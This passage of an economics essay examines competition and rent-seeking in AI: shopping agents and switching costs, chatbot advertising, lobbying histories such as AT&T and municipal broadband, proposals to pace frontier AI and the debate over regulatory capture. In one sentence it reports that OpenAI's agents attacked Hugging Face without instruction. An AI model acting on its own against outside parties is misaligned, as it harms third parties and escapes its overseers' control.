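Colville accepts that these dangers are smaller where people can easily change agents. Easy switching helps protect users from poor treatment by an agent, but it does less to limit the commissions merchants pay. If most shoppers use only one agent each, agents could compete hard for shoppers and still charge merchants a lot, as phone platforms can with app developers. Competition might return some of that money to shoppers as a free or better service.

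AI agents are still a minor route to online shoppers. The Autorité de la concurrence puts their share of traffic to shopping websites below 5%, but thinks it could reach 20% to 25% by 2030. Four months after Google launched its standard for shopping by agent, only 26 of the more than 3 million websites in one scan had adopted it, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Walmart's early sales through a checkout inside ChatGPT reportedly did three times worse than those through ordinary links to its site.

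According to the French authority, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together had more than 84% of the world market for agents in May 2026. The market is concentrated, but of the three companies only Google owns a phone operating system or a leading browser. The Open Markets report's headline prediction that the old gatekeepers will run the new gateway therefore fits Google much better than OpenAI or Anthropic.

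### What would keep people with one agent

When someone switches AI agents, payment details are the easiest thing to move, since re-entering a card number takes a minute. Permissions take longer, because an agent may have access to the person's email, calendar, bank and pharmacy, and each of these services has to approve the new agent. Memory is the hardest to move, because a useful agent has learned from its mistakes which airline its user refuses to fly with and which emails can wait.

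Suppose moving to another agent takes three hours of setting up and correcting errors, which a user values at $60. The user spends $500 a month through the present agent. If that agent starts steering purchases to sellers that pay it, and prices rise by 1%, the user loses $5 a month and would need a year to recover the cost of leaving. Good portability might cut the three hours to half an hour, worth $10, which the user would recover in two months.

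That assumes the user notices, but users don't see the sellers that an agent passed over. PPC Land reports that the French authority put 550 shopping questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their APIs. ChatGPT consulted Reddit for 87.4% of the questions about what to buy but cited it in only 1% of its answers. The authority says the tests are not statistically significant, and consulting a page without citing it is not bias. But a shopper reading those answers could not have known where the advice came from. Google kept its hold on search partly because users were inattentive, even though they could switch for free, so portability alone may not do much to discipline an agent.

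The French authority recommends that users be able to change agents without significant loss of information or functionality. A file of the facts an agent remembers would meet part of that aim. Moving permissions to a new agent would require a common standard that banks, shops and email providers also accept.

Those businesses can refuse an agent. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 over Comet, a browser whose agent shopped on Amazon through customers' own accounts. In March 2026 a federal judge sided with Amazon at an early stage of the case, and Perplexity appealed. Amazon cites security and the quality of shopping, but it also sells the advertisements that an agent would skip and has its own shopping assistant. EBay changed its terms in the winter of 2025–26 to forbid agents that buy without human review.

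Refusing to deal with personal agents works best for the largest sellers. A bicycle shop that gets 5% of its visitors from agents can turn them away and lose few sales, but at 25% it would have to accept almost any terms. Amazon could hold out much longer, because an agent that cannot buy from Amazon is less useful to its owner. If personal agents become gateways, the old platforms may be the only sellers strong enough to bargain with them.

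### Advertising in chatbots

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in the United States for people on ChatGPT's free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It said the ads would be labelled and kept separate from the answers, and would not influence them. Only about 50 million of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users paid for a subscription.

Meta earned about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or nearly $50 for each of its 3.3 billion daily users. At that rate, ChatGPT's free users would bring in about $41 billion a year, as much as OpenAI's total annual revenue at its third-quarter pace. OpenAI is unlikely to get near that soon, because a person who visits once a week sees fewer advertisements than one who scrolls every day. At a tenth of Meta's rate, the free users would bring in about $4 billion a year.

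Income on that scale would not necessarily be a rent, because AI costs much more to supply than a social network. The French authority cites an estimate by the consultancy EY that a multi-step agent task cost $1.20 on average in 2026. A free user who asked for one such task a week would cost about $62 a year, more than Meta earns from a typical user. Advertising could pay for conversation, but free agents would probably need another source of income, most obviously a commission on purchases.

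Rivals have made the absence of advertisements a selling point. Perplexity stopped testing them in early 2026 for fear of losing users' trust, and Anthropic said in February that Claude would stay free of them. Anthropic can forgo advertising revenue more easily than OpenAI because businesses provide most of its revenue. As long as such alternatives exist, a chatbot that fills its answers with paid recommendations risks losing the users who notice.

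### Evidence that distribution is not enough

ChatGPT and Claude both reached users without a phone, browser or office suite to distribute them. Visits to Claude's website rose from 203 million in January 2026 to 722 million in March, by Besanson's figures. Microsoft had almost every distribution advantage, yet only 15 million of its 450 million business seats, about 3%, included a paid Copilot subscription by early 2026. Copilot's share of people who pay for AI fell from 18.8% to 11.5% in six months. Copilot now also offers Claude, so customers can reach a rival's model through the product that was supposed to keep them with OpenAI, Microsoft's partner.

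Google did better with Gemini than Microsoft did with Copilot. The Gemini app grew from 450 million monthly users to 750 million during 2025. Google's models also improved that year, so Android and Chrome do not account for all of the growth, but distribution may still help a good product despite Copilot's failure. ChatGPT also had a long head start, whereas a newcomer in 2026 would have to win people over from assistants that are already on their phones and have information about their habits.

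Agents could also weaken other companies' hold on their customers. Suppose a household pays its insurer $120 a year more than a rival would charge, because comparing policies and filling in forms would take an evening that it values at $150. If an agent cuts the time needed to $20 worth, the household switches, and an insurer can no longer overcharge it by more than $20. Agents may also reduce Amazon's advertising income. The bicycle shop pays for the top of the page because shoppers rarely look further down, but an agent can read every listing in seconds.

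According to Colville, early users have already had agents compare health insurance plans. The savings depend on the agent choosing in its user's interest rather than that of whoever pays it. A shop that stops paying Amazon to appear at the top of the page may have to pay the agent's owner for a recommendation instead.

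## Rent-seeking through government

Most of the barriers described so far come from costs, technology or customers' habits. Governments can create others, and a firm may find it cheaper to lobby for one than to build a better product. In Tullock's terms, that lobbying is rent-seeking if it gains or protects a rent without adding to output.

### How a law creates a rent

New York City capped the number of its taxis in 1937. By 2014 a medallion, the licence to run a taxi, sold for over $1 million. Almost all of that price was the value of expected rent, since a taxi runs just as well without one. Uber's drivers didn't need medallions, and within about four years some medallions sold for less than $200,000.

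An exclusive franchise gives one company the sole right to serve an area. It can save money in a natural monopoly, but it keeps newcomers out even after a new technology makes competition cheap. A subsidy contains a rent if it is larger than needed to attract the investment. If a state gives $100 million in tax relief to a data centre that $60 million would have attracted, the other $40 million is rent. Banning a rival's product leaves customers with fewer alternatives, so the remaining sellers can charge more.

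American antitrust law does little to stop firms from seeking such rules. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that a group of railways had not violated antitrust law by campaigning together for legislation that would hurt truckers, whatever the railways' motive.

### AT&T's regulated monopoly

Bell's main telephone patents expired in 1893 and 1894, and thousands of independent companies entered the market. The number of American telephones rose from about 270,000 to 6 million by 1907, nearly half of them on independent networks. According to the economist Gerald Brock, Bell's return on investment averaged about 46% a year under the patents and 8% between 1900 and 1906. AT&T, Bell's parent company, cut prices, bought independents and refused to connect others to its long-distance lines.

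Theodore Vail, who became AT&T's president in 1907, wanted the country to have a single telephone system and accepted public regulation in return. The government was then preparing to enforce antitrust law against the company. On 19 December 1913, an AT&T vice-president, Nathan Kingsbury, wrote to the attorney general offering to sell AT&T's stake in the telegraph company Western Union, stop buying competing telephone companies, and connect independent ones to AT&T's long-distance lines.

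The Kingsbury Commitment did not oblige AT&T to connect its local networks to its competitors', although it looked like a victory for competition. A business that wanted to reach everyone in a town with two telephone companies still had to pay for two telephones. AT&T could also swap telephone exchanges with independent companies, which left each company with a local monopoly.

In 1921 Congress passed the Willis-Graham Act, which exempted telephone mergers from antitrust law if the Interstate Commerce Commission approved them. By 1934 the commission had approved 271 of AT&T's 274 requests, and AT&T had about four-fifths of the country's telephones. Many states also required a new company to prove a public need for its service before it could compete with an existing one.

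Others besides AT&T wanted this. Milton Mueller's history *Universal Service* (1997) argues that subscribers were tired of paying for two telephones, and that many independent telephone companies wanted permission to sell their businesses to AT&T. Regulators also limited AT&T's profits. The share of households with a telephone rose from 35% in 1920 to about 90% in 1970.

The monopoly's breadth is harder to justify. AT&T made its own telephones and forbade customers to attach anyone else's equipment. In 1955 the FCC upheld AT&T's ban on the Hush-A-Phone, a cup that fitted over the mouthpiece so that others couldn't overhear, but a court later overturned the decision. Even if local wires were a natural monopoly, attachments like this were not. Long-distance calls stopped needing a single network once companies could carry them by microwave radio, but the government didn't break up AT&T until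 1984, seven decades after Kingsbury's letter.

### State laws against municipal broadband

Wilson, a city of about 50,000 people in North Carolina, opened its own fibre network, Greenlight, in 2008 after private providers declined to build one. Time Warner Cable, the local cable company, backed a series of bills to restrict such networks, and one became law in 2011. The law requires a city network to charge enough to cover its costs, including taxes and financing costs that a private company would pay but the city does not. It also requires the city to hold a vote before borrowing to build a network. The law exempted existing networks from some of these rules but limited them to set areas.

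*Dialing Up the Dollars* (2012), by the National Institute on Money in State Politics, found that legislators who voted for the bill had received, on average, 76% more from telecoms donors than those who voted against it. Donors may give to politicians who already agree with them, so this does not show that the money changed votes. The companies openly supported the bill. The American Legislative Exchange Council, whose members include companies and state legislators, had published a similar model bill years earlier.

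In 2015, the FCC tried to override the North Carolina law and a similar one in Tennessee, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2016 that the agency lacked the power. By then, Greenlight had extended its service to Pinetops, a town of about 1,300 people. Wilson prepared to disconnect Pinetops, but the legislature passed a temporary exemption that would end once a private company offered fibre there.

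Municipal networks can put taxpayers' money at risk. Provo, Utah, borrowed $39 million to build one and sold it to Google for $1 in 2013. Yoo and Pfenninger's *Municipal Fiber in the United States* (2017) studied 20 projects with separate accounts and found only two on course to repay their debts on time. Rules that make a city count its costs honestly or ask its voters before borrowing address this risk. It is much harder to defend a rule that stops a finished network from serving a neighbouring town that wants to buy from it, because the rule mainly benefits the company already serving that town.

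Colorado repealed its restrictions in 2023 and Minnesota in 2024, leaving about 16 states with such laws.

### The proposals to pace AI

In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *How to pace the US frontier*). The industry uses "frontier" to mean the most capable models.

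In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay published in September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing AI progress. The first was that AI was helping to build its own successors, so progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. The second was that in July OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that included China. He thought some coordination between companies would be "legally challenging" and need government support.

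In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation based on five principles. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the main provisions:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies, or private testers they license, would test frontier models.
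- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access its employees have.
- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve later ones for perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
- Government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.

Amodei still opposes a pause. According to Parekh, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the wait as an experiment and delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks.

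### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an agency or law comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture, as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). In October, he had objected more specifically to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which he warned would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

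He is probably right about the threshold. An H100 chip in a large training run performs about 400 trillion useful operations a second, so 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours. At October's rental price of $2.74 an hour, that costs $19 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The cost will keep falling as chips improve.

In *AI’s big beasts aren’t really scared of their products*, Cory Doctorow (2026) argues that customers can change chatbots so easily that the leading developers have to keep spending on new models just to maintain their position. They could avoid this by agreeing not to compete, but antitrust law forbids that, and Chinese open-weight models would still be available. In his view, fear of superintelligence may give the companies a way to get government help with both problems.

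The model of three developers in a $100 billion market shows why they would need help with both. Each spends $10 billion on training and makes a profit of $1.1 billion. If they agreed to halve their training budgets and customers spent as much as before, each would make $6.1 billion while customers got weaker models. But a fourth developer could then enter by spending $5 billion, which would reduce each firm's profit to $1.25 billion. An antitrust exemption would therefore bring the companies a lasting rent only if something else kept new competitors out.

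AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption to coordinate a slowdown, and the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson had already questioned the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety rules and an exemption (Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, but also propose a way to structure safety talks between the companies.

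### The House report on Chinese models

Chinese open-weight models are the rivals most likely to upset an agreement among American developers. In a November 2026 joint report with the House's China committee, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) compared the spread of these models to that of Huawei and ZTE equipment, which Congress spent $5 billion to remove from American telephone networks.

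Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen to handle about 80,000 customer-support interactions a day, and the maker of Cursor built its coding model on a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest ranking the House committees consulted.

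Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Whatever its security merits, such a ban would remove cheap rivals from part of the market. The law firm from the earlier example would pay up to $2.56 per contract for a closed model before switching to an open-weight one. If a ban left the firm with an alternative that cost $8 per contract in fees and errors, the closed model's developer could charge up to $5.50 without improving the model.

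Competition among American developers would probably keep the price below that. The committees also want an American open-weight programme, which could restore the old limit if it produced models as good and as cheap. But a ban can take effect long before anyone has trained a replacement.

Some of the security concerns are serious. The committees cite researchers who found that certain Chinese models wrote less secure code when a request mentioned politically sensitive topics. They also report that someone could spend about $4,400 to strip most of the safeguards from a model made by the Chinese company Zhipu, then use it to build cyberattacks. But attackers would ignore a rule about federal contracts, so a ban does much more to reduce flawed code in American products than to prevent attacks from outside.

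The evidence that American companies are becoming trapped is weaker. DoorDash told the committees that replacing one embedded model could take six months, but that it could switch models almost immediately for most other uses. A company that has downloaded a model can also keep running that version if the developer starts charging for the next one, as some Chinese developers have begun to do with large commercial users.

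The committees consulted frontier developers, who would gain from the restrictions, but that is not evidence that the developers wrote or requested them. Companies in the industry also have different interests. Parekh writes that Amodei and Nvidia's Jensen Huang have been on opposite sides over China and open-source AI all year. Nvidia can sell chips to anyone who runs a model, including a free one.

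### The reply to the charge

Many people who want to slow AI down have nothing to gain from protecting the labs, and they tend to find the labs' proposals too weak. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US negotiates with China. It estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares the 14-day version to a driver near a cliff in thick fog slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. The free-market R Street Institute opposes the bill in *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026).

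Support from these people is evidence against Doctorow's suggestion that the companies' fear is a cover story, though it does not prove that the danger is as great as the supporters think. The July letter is weaker evidence, because many of its signatories probably own shares in their employers.

Amodei's proposals would also burden the largest developers first, including his own company. In passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he writes that federal law should mostly be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states can be stricter, and that complying with it should not shield companies from lawsuits. A company seeking protection would normally want the opposite on both points. By contrast, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) found that OpenAI's blueprint from earlier in the year specified the overriding of state laws in far more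 detail than the tests and thresholds on which the system would depend.

The case for legal cover starts from a real problem. One company can slow down alone, and Sacks told Amodei in September to "go ahead, you guys are the frontier" (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). But a company that does so may lose customers to the others, and an agreement among them invites a lawsuit. Within days someone filed one, alleging that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business had coordinated a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026).

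Courts have reason to be wary of such agreements. In 1969 the big American carmakers settled a federal case that accused them of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a rule that kept engineers from bidding against each other on price. The engineers had argued that low bids led to unsafe buildings, but the court did not accept that competition itself was dangerous.

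Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, but many wanted the Justice Department or the FTC to give guidance on particular plans. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute suggests. Companies that want to share research on dangerous behaviour could ask for a ruling on that alone. An agreement to slow down is harder to justify under existing law. But if Congress imposed the same waiting period on every developer, the companies would not need to agree on one, and most of the case for an exemption would disappear.

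### Bootleggers and Baptists

The economist Bruce Yandle explained in 1983 how a rule can serve a public aim and a private interest at once. In the American South, Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought drinking was wrong, and their support gave politicians a respectable reason to act. Bootleggers supported the same bans because they profited when the legal shops closed for the day.

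The details of a rule often show who benefits from it. In the 1970s, power stations could reduce sulphur pollution by burning cleaner coal from the western states or fitting scrubbers, which remove sulphur from smoke. Environmentalists wanted cleaner air, and eastern mining interests wanted to keep selling their dirtier coal. The rules that followed in effect required new plants to fit scrubbers whichever coal they burned, so cleaner coal lost much of its advantage.

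Four questions help to separate the two interests: who bears the cost of a rule, whether small firms are exempt, whether the rule requires a result or prescribes the incumbents' methods, and who enforces it. Amodei's November outline is a good proposal to examine with these questions because it is the most detailed one from the labs.

The waiting period would hurt the leading developer most if it applied only to models better than any already in use, because followers could keep working without interruption. If it applied to any model much better than its own developer's last one, followers would have to wait too and the leader would keep its lead. The outline is unclear about which models the waiting period would cover. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after Amodei published the outline, which doesn't suggest investors expected a heavy cost. However, the price had fallen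 the week before and may have been recovering.

Fixed compliance costs would burden small firms much more than large ones. If evaluators, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, they would take 0.03% of Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter pace and 40% of the revenue of a start-up with $50 million in annual sales. The outline is aimed at frontier companies, but a law would have to define them. California's 2025 safety law reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have used more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model and have over $500 million in annual revenue. A similar revenue test in the federal law would answer most of Sacks's objection.

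The outline is more open to suspicion in the methods it requires. It would make every frontier company admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic already does, so rivals would have to copy an arrangement that Anthropic designed for itself. The law could instead require a safe result and let each company decide how to achieve it, but nobody can yet measure safety well enough to rely on that alone. Anthropic (2026) concedes in its June framework for federal law that frontier AI evaluation is a young discipline. A fair compromise would let companies use other methods if they could show a regulator that these worked as well.

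Enforcement is the hardest test to apply before an agency exists. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, replies that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The November outline partly answers this objection by letting the government block a model. But an agency with that power would need experts, and most of them work for the companies it would regulate. Relying on those experts can be dangerous. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, and two of the planes crashed. State laws and private lawsuits would let others act if the federal agency failed, so removing either from the final bill would make the charge of regulatory capture much stronger.

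## What past concentration predicts for AI

Critics and defenders of AI companies both argue from history. Forecasters call a group of similar past cases a reference class and use its record to predict the next case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky recommended this method in 1979 because people absorbed in the details of one project tend to ignore how similar projects usually turn out. The planning scholar Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues later found that 27 rail projects had attracted, on average, about half the passengers forecast, so anyone planning another line could start by halving the forecast.

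It is hard to say which past industries AI resembles, because the answer depends on how AI is classified. If it is an information industry, the closest comparisons are the telephone and Hollywood. If it is infrastructure, they are railways and power companies, and if it is a product with high fixed costs, they include airlines and memory chips. With so many candidates, people can choose cases that support what they already expect, such as AT&T and Google for a monopoly, or MySpace and long-distance fibre against one. The best protection is to decide which features matter, such as how easily customers can switch suppliers, before looking at how each case ended.

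Famous cases also make a biased sample. Suppose 100 firms each dominate a market, and 20 of them still do after 20 years. If historians write about 15 of those 20 and only 5 of the 80 that lost their position, readers who judge from these histories will think that 75% of dominant firms last, when the true figure is 20%.

Lists of once-dominant firms that declined can make dominance look more temporary than it is. In *The end of Internet history?* (2010), Wu named Yahoo, Microsoft and AOL as firms that had lost their former standing, but Microsoft is now the second-largest cloud company.

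### The Master Switch

In *The Master Switch* (2010), published fifteen years before *The Age of Extraction*, Tim Wu argued that information industries have followed a pattern he called "the Cycle". A new medium begins open, with amateurs and small firms trying out ideas. Customers tire of unreliable service, and a powerful businessman, often with the government's help, takes control of the industry and improves the service. The industry then stays closed, under one company or a cartel, until a new invention or the state breaks it open.

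The American telephone industry fits this pattern in its outcome, but less well in its cause. Independent companies still had 45% of the country's telephones in 1913, but AT&T later regained most of the market. To explain this, Wu emphasises AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, and J.P. Morgan's money. *Are Those Who Ignore History Doomed to Repeat It?*, a review of Wu's book by Decherney, Ensmenger and Yoo, shows that AT&T's purchases of independents fell sharply after the Kingsbury Commitment of 1913 and picked up again only in 1917. By then, most of the people likely to want a telephone had one, and many independents preferred to sell their businesses rather than compete for the remaining customers.

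The federal government then ran the telephone system for a year from August 1918. The postmaster general, Albert Burleson, wanted a single national service. He told companies to speed up their merger plans and approved 34 consolidations of competing systems.

AT&T's national reach probably mattered less than it seems, since two independent telephone companies reported that 97% or 98% of their calls were local. In Muncie, Indiana, Bell subscribers could call New York, while the independent company's subscribers could call neighbouring towns. Size alone does not seem to have ended competition in the industry. For AI, this history is a reason to watch not only the largest developer, but also whether smaller developers want to sell and whether a government would find one or two suppliers more convenient.

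Personal computers fit Wu's cycle badly. Wu contrasts the open Apple II with Apple's closed Macintosh, but Decherney and colleagues point out that the best-selling computer of all time, the Commodore 64, was not open either. The company behind the Altair 8800, an early kit computer, let anyone make parts for the machine, and competitors soon drove the company out of the market. IBM built its PC from parts that anyone could buy, but Microsoft kept control of the operating system and licensed it to IBM's imitators, which eventually made IBM irrelevant in the PC market. The hardware was open and the operating system was closed, and the operating system's owner made the most money. Teece's theory of complementary assets explains this better than a cycle does.

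The sociologist Paul Starr, writing in The American Prospect (2011), objected that Wu never explains what drives the Cycle, uses only American cases from the 20th century, and changes the meaning of "open" and "closed" from one chapter to the next. Book publishing doesn't follow the pattern. Wu blames the slow arrival of FM radio on David Sarnoff, the head of the broadcaster RCA, who had an interest in delaying it. Starr pointed out that FM was also slow to arrive in Australia, where Sarnoff had no such influence. Broadcasts began there in 1947, stopped in 1961 for lack of listeners and resumed in 1975.

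Other theories of how industries age predict different outcomes. Decherney and colleagues describe one by the business scholar Clayton Christensen, in which companies that make every part themselves do best while customers still want better performance. Once the product is good enough, specialists who supply one part gain ground, until competition returns to price and integrated companies regain the advantage. By this theory, Google would have an advantage in AI for as long as customers keep paying for better models. Another theory holds that companies integrate more after an industry settles on a standard design. A study of seven industries found that the car industry followed that path, but the other six showed no consistent pattern.

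Wu was less certain than his critics suggest. Scott Woolley, in Fortune's *The puzzling pessimism of Tim Wu* (2010), accused him of forcing history to fit his theory. Wu replied that the internet's future was an open question and gave reasons why it might escape the Cycle. Its design separates the transport of data from applications and content, Americans had become more suspicious of size, and venture capitalists now funded challengers, whereas Morgan had denied credit to AT&T's rivals. He cited network effects, economies of scale, and high initial costs with low marginal costs as reasons it might not.

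The internet's record since then is mixed. The protocols are still open and long-distance capacity became cheap, but Google kept its dominance of search. Wu thought social networking favoured a single firm. Facebook kept its network of acquaintances, but TikTok took much of Facebook users' time.

His point about finance applies only partly to AI. OpenAI and Anthropic raised enormous sums, but much of the money came from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, the incumbents that a challenger might have threatened.

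*The Master Switch* is useful as a warning that an open industry may not stay open. It is less useful as a forecast because it doesn't establish when an industry will close or what reliably causes it to.

### Concentration and profit in ten industries

The table compares eight older industries with AI models and AI chips. Each profit entry describes the usual outcome for the leading firms, unless it gives a period.

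| Industry | Cost structure | Network effects | Switching costs | Concentration | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone (US, to 1984) | Costly lines, cheap calls | Strong between unconnected networks | High once one company remained | AT&T with about 80% | 46% return under patents, 8% with rivals, then regulated |
| Home broadband (US) | Costly lines, cheap traffic | None | Moderate | One or two wired providers for most homes | Steady, but the lines tie up a lot of capital |
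| Long-distance fibre | Costly trenches, very cheap extra capacity | Some, through peering | Low | Five carriers with 80% in 2000 | Heavy losses and bankruptcies |
| PC operating systems | Costly to write, almost free to copy | Strong, through software | High | Windows on over 90% of PCs for years | Very high |
| Search | Costly index, cheap queries | Through usage data | Low | Google with about 90% | Very high |
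| Cloud | Costly data centres that must grow with sales | Weak | High for established software | Three companies with 61% | High at Amazon, low at CoreWeave |
| Airlines (US) | Costly flights, cheap extra passengers | Weak, through hubs | Low | Four airlines with about two-thirds | Low, with repeated bankruptcies |
| Memory chips | Very costly factories | None | Low | Three large producers | A heavy loss in 2023, an 80% margin in 2026 |
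| AI models | Costly training, plus inference that grows with sales | Weak | Low for simple uses, higher for agents | Three developers with 88% of company spending in 2025, by one estimate | Near zero at Anthropic, large losses at OpenAI |
| AI chips | Costly design, moderate production costs | Through Nvidia's software | High, but falling for the largest customers | Nvidia far ahead | Very high |

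In nearly every row of the table, high fixed costs accompany a small number of sellers, but they don't predict profit well. Of the eight older industries, only PC operating systems, search and cloud have given their leaders high profits year after year. In each, something besides size kept customers: Windows had the software written for it, Google had its data and default contracts, and cloud customers had trouble moving their systems to another provider.

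Airlines show how a concentrated industry can earn little. Suppose a flight with 150 seats costs $18,000 to operate, plus $20 for each passenger. If every seat sells, the airline breaks even at a fare of $140. If 30 seats are empty the day before departure, the airline is better off selling them at any fare above $20 than leaving them empty, and a competitor on the same route is in the same position. United went bankrupt in 2002, Delta in 2005 and American in 2011. The survivors merged, and U.S. airlines made record profits in 2015, but cheap fuel helped, and the pandemic ended the period of high profits.

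An unused hour of chip time can't be sold later, just like an empty seat on a flight that has left. This hardly matters while chips are scarce, but if half the chips in data centres ever sit idle, AI developers and cloud providers will be tempted to accept any price above the cost of electricity.

On these features, AI models are closer to airlines and memory chips than to search or operating systems. They have no strong network effect, and customers can still switch between them for many uses. The main difference is that customers see more variety among models than among memory chips or flights on the same route, which lets several developers charge more than marginal cost. AI chips are closest to PC operating systems, because years of software written for Nvidia's chips make rival chips less attractive. Sellers of AI chips also benefit from a shortage, as memory makers do.

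Three of the eight industries in the comparison are profitable, but all eight were hand-picked, so this doesn't mean AI developers have a 38% chance of lasting profits. The results also depend on when each industry is observed. Long-distance fibre looked like a secure oligopoly in 2000, and memory chips looked like a terrible business in 2023. Amazon lost money for years before it became very profitable, so the entry for AI models may look quite different in a decade.

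### Forecasts from 2023

Several people tried to predict AI's market structure in the year after ChatGPT appeared, which makes it possible to check their reasoning against results.

Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, forecast that the most capable models would tend towards natural monopoly, while less capable models would face intense competition. They based this on high training costs, very low costs of serving customers, scarce inputs and the advantages of moving first. They thought the leading producers might eventually need to be regulated like public utilities.

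The second half of the forecast was right. By December 2025, 75 developers of open-weight models were competing on OpenRouter alone. The first half is harder to judge, because Vipra and Korinek allowed for "a single, or a small number of, producers". The market has a small number and shows little sign of shrinking to one. OpenAI, the clear leader in mid-2023, kept the largest consumer audience but lost its lead in revenue to Anthropic, so moving first helped less than they expected. Serving customers also turned out to be expensive. They were right to worry that developers would move into their customers' markets. Anthropic, for example, released Claude Code, which competes with its customer Cursor. By 2025 Korinek and Vipra treated natural monopoly as one of several possible outcomes.

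Britain's competition authority, the CMA, published its first review, *AI Foundation Models*, the same month. The review found significant competition and innovation at the time, according to a summary of the same title by the law firm Sidley. Cooley's *UK Antitrust Regulator Outlines Guiding Principles for AI Foundation Model Market* describes the danger that successful early developers would entrench themselves through economies of scale and feedback from users. A good outcome would be a market where a range of developers could get computing power, data and money on reasonable terms and challenge the early leaders.

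That has largely happened at the top of the market, where Anthropic, xAI and others obtained what they needed, though often on expensive terms. But the CMA had set out conditions for good and bad outcomes without giving probabilities, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with what it said.

Seven months later the CMA said it had "real concerns". The CMA's *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) counted more than 90 partnerships involving Nvidia and five big technology companies, and named three risks. These make a better test:

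- **Owners of computing power and other inputs might restrict access.** Shortages have made chips expensive, but the cloud companies have mostly competed to supply the leading developers.
- **Companies that control access to users might favour their own AI.** Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp is a clear example.
- **Partnerships might strengthen the incumbents.** The evidence is mixed, since OpenAI and Anthropic now buy from several clouds but still have cloud companies as shareholders.

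The same report warned that the market could tip to one or a few providers if it had strong returns to data, personalisation or network effects. Of these, personalisation has grown the most since then, as chatbots have begun to retain information about their users.

The boldest forecast came from a leaked Google memo, which Patel and Ahmad (2023) published in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. Fortune (2023) attributes it to Luke Sernau, a senior engineer. A moat is a business advantage that competitors cannot easily overcome. The memo argued that free models would overtake Google and OpenAI, that people would not pay for a restricted model when a comparable free one existed, and that small models would win because developers could improve them faster. It named Meta as the one clear winner because outsiders were improving its leaked LLaMA model for free.

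Most of these predictions failed. Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and closed models earn nearly all model revenue. The leading developers also kept spending more on training. Open-weight models did become very good, but Chinese developers, whose models many American companies now use, gained more from that than Meta did.

The memo's own evidence shows its mistake. It cited Koala, which cost $100 to train and came close to ChatGPT in people's preferences, and Vicuna, which cost $300 and roughly matched Google's Bard chatbot in a test judged by GPT-4. Those prices covered only adapting LLaMA, and Meta had already paid for the expensive part, which was training LLaMA itself. The memo also praised LoRA, a cheap technique for adapting models that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights alone. Vipra and Korinek made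 a similar objection to the memo that September, pointing to the barriers to building a leading model.

The memo's claim that OpenAI had no moat has held up better than the argument for it. OpenAI did lose its lead, and it has large revenue without a reliable profit, as one would expect of a company with no moat. But the challengers predicted in the memo were amateurs with laptops, and the most successful ones were other rich developers of closed models.

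### Gahntz's four scenarios

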